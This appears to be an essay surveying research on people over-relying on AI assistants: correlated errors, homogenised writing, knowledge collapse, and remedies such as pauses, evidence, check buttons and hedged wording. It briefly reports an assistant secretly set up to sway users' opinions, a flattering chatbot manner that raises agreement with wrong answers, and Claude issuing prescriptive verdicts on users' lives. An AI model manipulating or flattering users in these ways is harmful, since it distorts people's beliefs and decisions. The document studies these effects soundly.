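Deferring can help each person but harm the group. Suppose 1,001 people vote independently on a yes-or-no question of fact, and each has a 70% chance of being right. On average 701 are right, and the chance that the majority is wrong is less than one in a trillion trillion trillion. The French mathematician Condorcet showed in 1785 that the majority of such a group becomes more reliable as the group grows, as long as each member is right more than half the time.

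Now suppose they all follow one assistant that is right 90% of the time. Each of them is better informed than before, but they all make the same mistakes, so the majority is wrong 10% of the time.

It doesn't take all 1,001 to produce this result:

| People who follow the assistant | Chance that the majority is right |
|---|---|
| 0 to 200 | almost 100% |
| 250 | 99.8% |
| 286 | 95% |
| 300 | 92% |
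| 350 or more | 90% |

When the assistant is wrong, all its followers vote for the wrong answer, and the other voters can outvote them only if there are enough of them. With 286 followers, about 500 of the 715 independent voters will be right, so the vote could go either way. Once more than two sevenths of the group follow the assistant, the majority soon becomes no more reliable than the assistant. Yet each follower has raised their own accuracy from 70% to 90% by following the assistant, as Daniel should do with photographs in good light.

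People don't vote on most of the questions they ask, though. If each of the 1,001 wants to know whether a mushroom is safe to eat, the number who get it wrong matters, and following the assistant cuts the average from 300 to 100. But they all make the same mistake together. Nine times out of ten nobody is poisoned, and the tenth time everybody is, because no one is left who judges the mushroom for themselves.

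The example also overstates the accuracy of independent voters, because real people read the same newspapers and repeat the same rumours. Suppose that on one question in five a popular error leaves each person only 40% likely to be right, while on the others each is 77.5% likely to be right. Their average is still 70%, but the majority is wrong on every question with a popular error, so it is right only 80% of the time. A single assistant that is right 90% of the time would then be more accurate than the majority, as well as more accurate than each person alone. How much a society loses by following one adviser therefore depends on how independently its members were thinking before.

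Using several assistants helps if they make different mistakes. If a group splits evenly between three assistants, each right 90% of the time and with independent errors, the majority is right about 97% of the time. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Elliot Kim and colleagues, 2025) found that models' errors are largely not independent. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time.

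### Whether writing and views are becoming more alike

If many people take ideas from the same few assistants, their work should become more similar. Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser (2024) tested this by having about 300 people write very short stories, some with ideas from GPT-4. Readers rated the stories with AI ideas as better, and the least creative writers improved most. But the stories with AI ideas were also more similar to one another than those written without them.

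Dhruv Agarwal and colleagues (2025) gave AI writing suggestions to 118 people from India and the United States who were writing about topics such as food and festivals. The suggestions made the Indian participants' writing more like the Americans'. Vishakh Padmakumar and He He (2024) found that argumentative essays became more alike when people wrote them with a model trained on human feedback, but not when they used an earlier model without that training. The extra similarity came from the text the model contributed, while the passages people wrote themselves stayed as varied as before.

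That last finding is mildly reassuring, because it suggests people don't quickly start to think like the model. Opinions may be easier to change than style. Maurice Jakesch and colleagues (2023) had 1,506 people write about whether social media is good for society, some of them with an assistant secretly set up to favour one side. The assistant shifted both what people wrote and the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards. An assistant with a slight bias, intended or not, could push millions of people in the same direction.

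An assistant could also narrow what people consider without favouring a side. If it always lists the same four considerations about felling a tree, everyone who asks may overlook a fifth.

People's views can become more alike for good reasons, such as when everyone stops believing a false rumour, so on questions of fact it matters most whether people are converging on the truth. It is harder to see a benefit when stories or festivals become more alike. But these experiments compare people using AI with people working alone, and most people were already reading the same bestsellers. None of the experiments shows that writing stays more uniform after people stop using the assistant.

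### How shared knowledge could collapse

Two theoretical models describe how a society could end up knowing less because it has a good assistant. In *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse* (2024), Andrew Peterson represents knowledge as a bell-shaped curve, with common ideas in the middle and rare ones in the tails. People add to public knowledge by drawing from the whole curve at full cost or by using AI, which is cheaper but draws only from around the middle. In his standard simulation, making AI 20% cheaper leaves public beliefs 2.3 times as far from the truth as with no discount. This effect is smaller if people quickly notice that rare ideas have become valuable and go back to drawing from the whole curve.

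Peterson assumes that AI gives people only mainstream knowledge. That fits a user who accepts the first answer, but someone can also ask an assistant for the minority view or an obscure source. Ruth would never have found a specialist on root-rotting fungi by herself, so a chatbot makes rare knowledge easier for her to find.

*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, by Daron Acemoglu, Dingwen Kong and Asuman Ozdaglar (2026), doesn't need that assumption. In its model, a good decision takes both general knowledge, such as which fungi rot roots, and particular knowledge, such as what is wrong with a given beech. Someone who investigates their own case learns about it and adds a little to general knowledge. An assistant that gives good advice on the particular case removes the reason to investigate, so general knowledge stops growing. Because general knowledge also makes investigating more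 worthwhile, people investigate even less as it shrinks. If the assistant is accurate enough and people readily cut back their effort, general knowledge eventually disappears. People may then be worse off with a very accurate assistant than with a moderately accurate one. In the model, better ways of pooling what people learn always help.

A simple example shows how much that feedback matters. Suppose gardeners share 1,000 notes on an online forum. A tenth of the notes go out of date each year and the gardeners write 100 new ones, so the total holds steady. An assistant then answers half their questions, and they write half as many notes. If they write a fixed 50 a year, the total falls towards 500 and stays there. But if they write less as the forum becomes less useful, adding one new note a year for every 20 that exist, the total shrinks by 5% a year. It halves in about 14 years and keeps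 falling towards zero. To tell which case applies, researchers would have to measure whether the number of new notes depends on the number already there.

Acemoglu and colleagues prove what follows from their assumptions, but they don't estimate how close any real society is to the threshold. They also take the assistant's accuracy as given. If its advice grew worse as general knowledge shrank, people might notice and start investigating again, though perhaps too late if few still had the skill. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, similarly hypothesize that AI will make whole professions worse at noticing and correcting mistakes, but they haven't measured this.

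They also discuss model collapse, in which AI models trained on text from earlier models get worse, losing rare material first. They think its severity will depend on whether developers keep access to fresh human data. The problem Acemoglu and colleagues describe is separate and could occur even if the models never got worse, but a shortage of new human notes would contribute to both.

Another objection is that AI now produces general knowledge too. Alpöge and Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis added to what mathematicians know, and programs could check it. An assistant is less likely to discover by itself that a new fungus has reached the beeches in Ruth's county, because someone has to go out and look. So the risk of collapse is probably greater for local, practical knowledge than for mathematics.

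The best evidence that people are contributing less comes from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions in public. Maria del Rio-Chanona and colleagues (2024) found that activity there fell by about 25% in the six months after ChatGPT's release, compared with similar sites in Russia and China, where access to ChatGPT was limited, and with mathematics forums, where it was then less useful. The drop extended beyond beginners' questions and duplicates. Assistants have become much better at programming since then, partly because developers can train them on code that a computer checks automatically. The pessimistic view predicts that they would eventually have run short of material, since they had learned a good deal of programming from sites like this one. Computers can't check gardening advice in the same way, so developers have no similar substitute for gardeners'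 notes.

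## Reducing excess deference without losing the help

A good remedy makes people accept fewer of an assistant's wrong answers without making them reject more of its right ones. Not using an assistant is the surest way to avoid depending on it, but it also means giving up the right answers. Raees and Papangelis quote a similar definition of appropriate reliance, which requires people to tell right advice from wrong and act on the difference. Daniel, the bird photographer, did not meet this standard when he became more sceptical about everything, because he lost more good advice than bad.

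### Making people think before they accept

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca and colleagues (2021) showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly 75% of the time. Three versions of the task delayed the AI's suggestion until people had answered on their own, clicked a button, or waited 30 seconds. Other versions showed the suggestion immediately, with an explanation.

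When the AI was wrong, people chose the ingredient it suggested 48% of the time with a pause and 64% without one. But their accuracy over all the questions was almost the same, at 57% with a pause and 56% without, so the pause must have lost them roughly as many correct answers when the AI was right as it gained them when the AI was wrong. A rough calculation from the published averages puts their accuracy when the AI was right at 67% with a pause and 72% without. They also found the versions with a pause more complex.

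In later tests reported in *AI Watchdog* (2026), three interventions of this kind failed to reduce bias among 373 people judging psychiatric patients' risk of violence, particularly among those who don't enjoy hard thinking.

A pause might work better if it gave people something definite to look for, but an experiment by Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) gives this idea little support. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, 214 people reviewed AI-written drafts, some with planted errors, along with the AI's plan for each. Some people had to identify the plan's assumptions, some had to say what would happen if a step changed, some did both and some did neither. Looking for assumptions worked significantly better than asking "what if", but not significantly better than doing nothing extra. After adjustment for differences between people and tasks,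 the people who looked for assumptions were less accurate than those who did nothing extra. The paper still recommends looking for assumptions, despite these results.

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, measured both kinds of error. They gave 400 people two hard logic questions from the American law school entrance test and two photographs of jars of beans to count. Everyone answered, saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again. On the logic questions, the researchers made the advice right half the time. These are the results where the advice differed from a person's first answer:

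| How the advice appeared | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 66% | 56% |
| With a reminder to verify it | 71% | 44% |
| With uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% |
| With the reasoning but no final answer | 58% | 37% |

The last two versions made people more cautious about all advice, although the drops in following right advice could be chance. If the drops are real, they matter more as assistants improve. Suppose an assistant is right in 79 of every 100 disagreements, as Daniel's is in ordinary light. Leaving out the final answer would stop people from following about 4 wrong answers and about 6 right ones. Highlighting would stop them from following about 4 wrong answers and 11 right ones. These figures overstate the benefit of both methods, because many people who reject wrong advice had a wrong answer of their own.

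Only the reminder helped on both counts. But on the bean task it didn't significantly change how well people told good advice from bad, and with so many comparisons, one good result could easily be luck. Bo and colleagues also suspect that people would stop noticing a reminder that appears under every answer. People rated all three altered versions of the advice less helpful, and on the bean task they spent nearly twice as long on advice that left out the answer.

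### Giving people something to check

An explanation can help people spot a mistake, but it can also make a wrong answer more convincing. Blanchard and colleagues report that cited sources reduce reliance on wrong answers, whereas explanations alone can increase reliance on both right and wrong answers. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies with 731 people in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem. For example, following a route drawn through a maze is quicker than finding one. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) adds that an explanation can be persuasive without reflecting how the model reached its answer.

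In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 people to judge an AI's verdicts on eight claims, such as whether a windmill can ever generate as much energy as it took to build. Half the verdicts were wrong. People could accept a verdict or ask for more research, and could click to open the two documents behind it on the same page. Some also saw an explanation of the verdict, others saw an explanation of the AI's uncertainty, and the rest saw neither.

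People accepted 73% of the right verdicts and 36% of the wrong ones, and the type of explanation made no significant difference. Among people given no explanation, 83% opened all the documents, compared with 55% to 57% of those given one. So the explanations saved some reading without making people noticeably more likely to accept wrong verdicts.

Every group had the evidence, so the experiment can't show how people would have done without it, or whether it explains the gap between 73% and 36%. Participants also lost nothing by asking for more research, whereas someone with a deadline might accept more verdicts. The evidence was two short documents beside the answer, and people might not open links to them. Warren and colleagues cite earlier work in which people clicked on at least one source only 22% to 28% of the time.

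A button that checks the answer requires less effort from the reader. McVerry (2026), in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, describes an experiment by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar in which 477 people asked a health chatbot a question and got false information, such as the claim that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy. Some people saw a small warning icon, some had to press a button that checked the answer, some could choose whether to press it, and some had neither icon nor button. Nearly half of those with a choice used the button. Trust fell only among people who pressed it, so the icon alone wasn't enough to lower trust.

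Those who chose to press the button may have been more suspicious to begin with. The chatbot also gave everyone false information, so the experiment can't show whether a check would make people doubt correct answers too. A good check should confirm correct answers, but one that draws on the same bad website as the chatbot would also confirm the chatbot's mistakes.

Whether people check a chatbot's answers at all seems to depend more on the person than on the question. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six questions, a chatbot that was right about half of them, and free use of the web. For every question, 82 people visited ordinary websites, while 63 never did. More visits to ordinary websites didn't predict better answers, partly because the researchers had chosen questions on which search results tend to mislead. More visits to other AI tools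 did predict better answers. An optional check will therefore miss many of the people who need it, and a compulsory one will waste the time of people who already check everything.

### Sounding less sure, or less friendly

Developers can also change how an assistant talks. An opening such as "I'm not sure, but" made people less likely to follow wrong answers in an experiment cited by *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026), although the effect depended on the wording. To pass both tests, the phrase has to appear mostly on wrong answers, not on every answer as a general warning.

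An assistant can also say nothing when it has little to add. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which people made a series of personal finance decisions with an AI that advised them either every time or only sometimes. The advice was always sound. When the AI advised only sometimes, people who considered themselves knowledgeable accepted more of its advice, apparently because they had less of it to weigh against their own views, while people who considered themselves less knowledgeable tended to accept less. Silence might therefore help an accountant who is tired of constant suggestions but make a beginner less likely to take good advice. The AI abstained at random, so an assistant that abstained only when it was likely to be wrong might do better with both groups.

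A friendly manner seems to increase agreement whether or not the assistant is right. In Yazan and colleagues' experiment, half the participants had a chatbot that used emojis and opened with "Amazing question!" This friendliness roughly doubled the odds that people would agree with a wrong answer. It nearly doubled the odds for right answers too, though that result narrowly missed statistical significance. A plainer manner would probably reduce agreement with right answers about as much as with wrong ones, so an assistant that is usually right might do more good by staying friendly. The case for a plain manner is stronger when the assistant is often wrong about the subject.

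### Warnings, feedback and the law

Most chatbots already display a warning that they can make mistakes. Such warnings can lower people's stated trust in an assistant without changing how much they rely on it. In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), people who read about the risks of using AI for health information rated their trust in it at 2.73 out of 5, compared with 3.13 for those who didn't. They also said they were less willing to follow its advice, but they were not significantly less confident in their decisions. Blanchard and colleagues describe two tests that measured influence more directly. In one, medical students took as much diagnostic advice from ChatGPT with the standard warning as without it. In the other, a lesson about sources made people more sceptical of AI in general but didn't significantly reduce the influence of the false claims they read.

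Warnings about where an assistant goes wrong look more promising. Blanchard and colleagues cite a study in which descriptions of an AI's typical failures helped people catch its errors in three kinds of task. Nadia, who runs the advice centre, could already write such a warning. In her test, the assistant was much weaker on debt than on housing, so she can tell volunteers to check every debt answer with a caseworker. They would lose little of its help with housing.

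Nadia could also let volunteers practise. Jones and colleagues found that people adjusted to a chatbot's accuracy only when they learned the right answers. In Shaw and Nave's experiment, feedback combined with pay for right answers passed both tests. Nadia could take 30 old cases with known outcomes, show volunteers the assistant's answers, have them decide which to follow, and then tell them what was right. This would take an afternoon, and she would have to repeat it when the assistant changed. If volunteers then start rejecting good housing answers, the practice has taught them to distrust the assistant instead of judging its answers.

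Regulators can require companies to tell people that they are dealing with an AI, but experiments have often found advice equally persuasive whether it is labelled as coming from an AI or a human. Holding companies responsible for wrong answers may do more. Blanchard and colleagues describe a case in which Air Canada argued that its chatbot was a separate entity. The tribunal rejected the argument and held the airline responsible for the chatbot's misleading information, even though the correct information was elsewhere on its website. Such a rule gives companies a reason to fix the answers, but it may also lead them to refuse questions they could have answered well.

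### Giving considerations instead of a verdict

When someone asks a personal question, an assistant can offer considerations and leave the conclusion to them. Cheng and colleagues propose this as an alternative to treating the assistant as an oracle, and users can ask for it themselves. It would replace the pattern Sharma and colleagues describe in some long conversations, where Claude told people what they "should" and "must" do about spending, dating and careers, and they adopted its judgements as their own standards.

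Nobody seems to have tested whether people decide better when an assistant gives them considerations instead of a verdict. Considerations may also steer people. In Tamura and colleagues' experiment, about a third of people reversed their moral judgements after reading arguments for the other side. An assistant that lists three reasons for one side and one for the other has in effect given a verdict. A balanced list can also mislead when the question has a clear answer.

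These remedies need different people to act, and each can fail in its own way:

| Remedy | Who has to act | Main cost | How failure would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer first, or wait | User, teacher or designer | Time and annoyance | People type anything to reach the advice |
| Evidence beside the answer | Designer | Reading time | People leave the documents unopened |
| A button that checks | Designer | An extra step | Only people who already had doubts press it |
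| Expressing doubt or declining | Developer | Fewer firm answers | Doubt is as common on right answers as on wrong ones |
| Plainer manner | Developer, or user through settings | A less pleasant assistant | People reject more right answers |
| Notes on known weak points | Employer or teacher | Regular testing | The notes describe an old version |
| Practice with feedback | Employer or teacher | Staff time | People reject right and wrong answers alike |
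| Liability for wrong answers | Regulator or court | Legal expense | Companies refuse ordinary questions |
| Considerations, no verdict | User or developer | Slower decisions | The list favours one side, or hides a clear answer |

### A dose of medicine

Suppose Leila's four-year-old son has a fever. He weighs 16 kilograms, and she has a bottle of children's paracetamol. She asks an assistant how much to give him, and it says 10 millilitres.

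This question has a right answer, and Leila has no way of working it out. Guessing a dose first would not help her, and neither would a list of considerations. She should largely defer to the assistant, but the answer depends on the strength of the medicine, which the assistant may not know. If the bottle contains 120 milligrams in every 5 millilitres, 10 millilitres contains 240 milligrams, a usual dose for a child of his age. Another common bottle contains 250 milligrams in every 5 millilitres, so 10 millilitres would contain 500 milligrams, more than twice that dose.

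The best remedy here is evidence that is easier to check than the problem is to solve. Leila can read the strength on the bottle and the dose for his age on the leaflet in about a minute. If the leaflet gives a different dose from the assistant, or the bottle isn't meant for his age, she should ring a pharmacist before giving him any. Suppose the assistant gets the dose wrong once in 200 such questions, and checking the leaflet catches nine in ten of those mistakes. A wrong dose then gets through once in 2,000 questions. If she misreads the leaflet, she will make an unnecessary call, but she won't end up rejecting the right dose. The check fails if she just looks for "10 ml" on the leaflet and stops when she finds it.

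*Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025) argues that accepting wrong advice is the worse error in medical care, because a wrong dose can harm a patient while caution is usually safe. That is true for a child with a mild fever, who can wait ten minutes for someone to check the advice, but not for somebody having a severe allergic reaction, who needs adrenaline at once. The check must therefore be quick enough for the illness, and in an emergency the person to ask is the ambulance call handler.

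### A friend's wrongdoing

Sam's friend Joe is treasurer of a children's football club. Sam sees a bank statement showing that Joe has taken £600 of the club's money and paid back £200. He asks an assistant whether to report Joe.

Some of what Sam needs to know is factual. The club's rules may specify who must be told about missing money, and the assistant can help him find the passage. He can defer to the assistant on the rules, as Leila does on the dose, and check them the same way. There may also be an innocent explanation, such as a bill Joe paid for the club, which Sam can discover only by asking.

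Sam also has to decide what he owes Joe and the parents who paid the money in, which is a different kind of question. There is no record of the assistant answering such questions better than he does, and he will have to explain his decision to Joe or the committee, neither of whom will be satisfied with "The assistant told me to." It is better for him to write down what he is inclined to do, then ask the assistant what each person affected could fairly say and what he may have overlooked. To guard against a one-sided list, he can ask for the best case for reporting Joe and, in a new conversation, the best case for speaking to Joe first. This might take an evening, and it hasn't worked if he still can't explain his choice.

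A verdict can be useful even here if Sam uses his reaction to it to learn what he prefers. Cheng and colleagues cite research in which people's feelings about the result of a coin toss reflected what they already preferred. If the assistant says "report him" and Sam is disappointed, he learns that he was hoping for a different answer. That doesn't tell him what is right, since he may only want to avoid a quarrel.

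The answer would be different if Joe were a nurse taking painkillers meant for patients. Patients could be suffering that night, and an assistant that offered Sam a balanced list would fail them. It should tell him plainly to report the theft and explain why. As David Enoch argued, a person's wish to think for himself doesn't justify exposing others to the risk that he is wrong.

### A poem

Omar's cousin sends him a poem by a writer he has never heard of, and he wonders whether it is any good. If an assistant describes it as "derivative but tender", he will probably see it that way too. Made-up ratings shifted people's opinions even of a programme they had just watched, so he should read the poem before he sees anyone's verdict.

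A reader goes through a poem twice, once aloud, and marks one line he likes and one that puzzles him. Then he asks the assistant about the puzzling line. The assistant may tell him that a word had another meaning when the poet was writing, which he can look up, or that the last line repeats the rhythm of the first, which he can hear for himself. Either could change his opinion of the poem without his deferring to the assistant on whether it is good. If he can't find what the assistant praises, he can leave the question open and try again in a year.

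The same remedy did very little for people choosing ingredients, where rejecting right advice did as much harm as accepting wrong advice. Omar loses almost nothing if he wrongly dislikes a poem, and poems are meant to be read. He could tell the remedy was failing if his opinion always came to match the assistant's and he could never point to the line that changed his mind.

A reader who only wants something to read doesn't need to be so careful. If he has 300 poems and an hour, he can let the assistant choose ten. If he wants its opinion of a poem he wrote, he should present the poem as a stranger's, since the assistant may otherwise flatter him.

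### Whether the friction is worth it

One objection to these remedies is that they are paternalistic. An adult who asks for a verdict has decided what help he wants, and an assistant that answers with questions replaces his idea of good thinking with its developer's. Delays and compulsory buttons also burden everyone, including people who were already careful.

Many people want some of this friction themselves, which partly answers the objection. After seeing the analysis, the people who donated their chat histories to Cheng and colleagues often said they intended to ask for fewer verdicts. A setting that offers considerations first would help them keep to that plan. But nearly half the donors were content with how much they used AI, so the evidence supports making the setting optional. Users who still want an opinion after hearing the considerations should get one.

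The charge of paternalism is much weaker when somebody else bears the risk. Few people object to making pilots go through a checklist, because it protects the passengers. Similarly, a hospital that makes a nurse check a dose is protecting the patient, and Nadia's rule about debt protects clients who never chose to rely on a chatbot.

The other objection is that friction will become pointless as assistants improve. Bo and colleagues suggest that avoiding underreliance may matter more as AI becomes more capable than people. This seems right for general friction. Leaving out the final answer on their logic questions could help only if the assistant was right in fewer than about 70% of disagreements, and good assistants already do better than that on many subjects. Delaying every answer would mostly make people slower to reach the truth, and some would give up first.

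A check on a known weak point is easier to defend, because it applies only where the assistant still makes mistakes and can end when they do. If the assistant gets 97% of debt questions right in Nadia's next test, she should stop sending every debt answer to a caseworker and keep the check for the few where a mistake could lead to a client losing their home. Better assistants may also make some checks unnecessary, for example by asking Leila which bottle she has before naming a dose. But Sam would still need to explain himself to Joe however accurate the assistant became, and its accuracy wouldn't be a reason for Omar to skip the poem.
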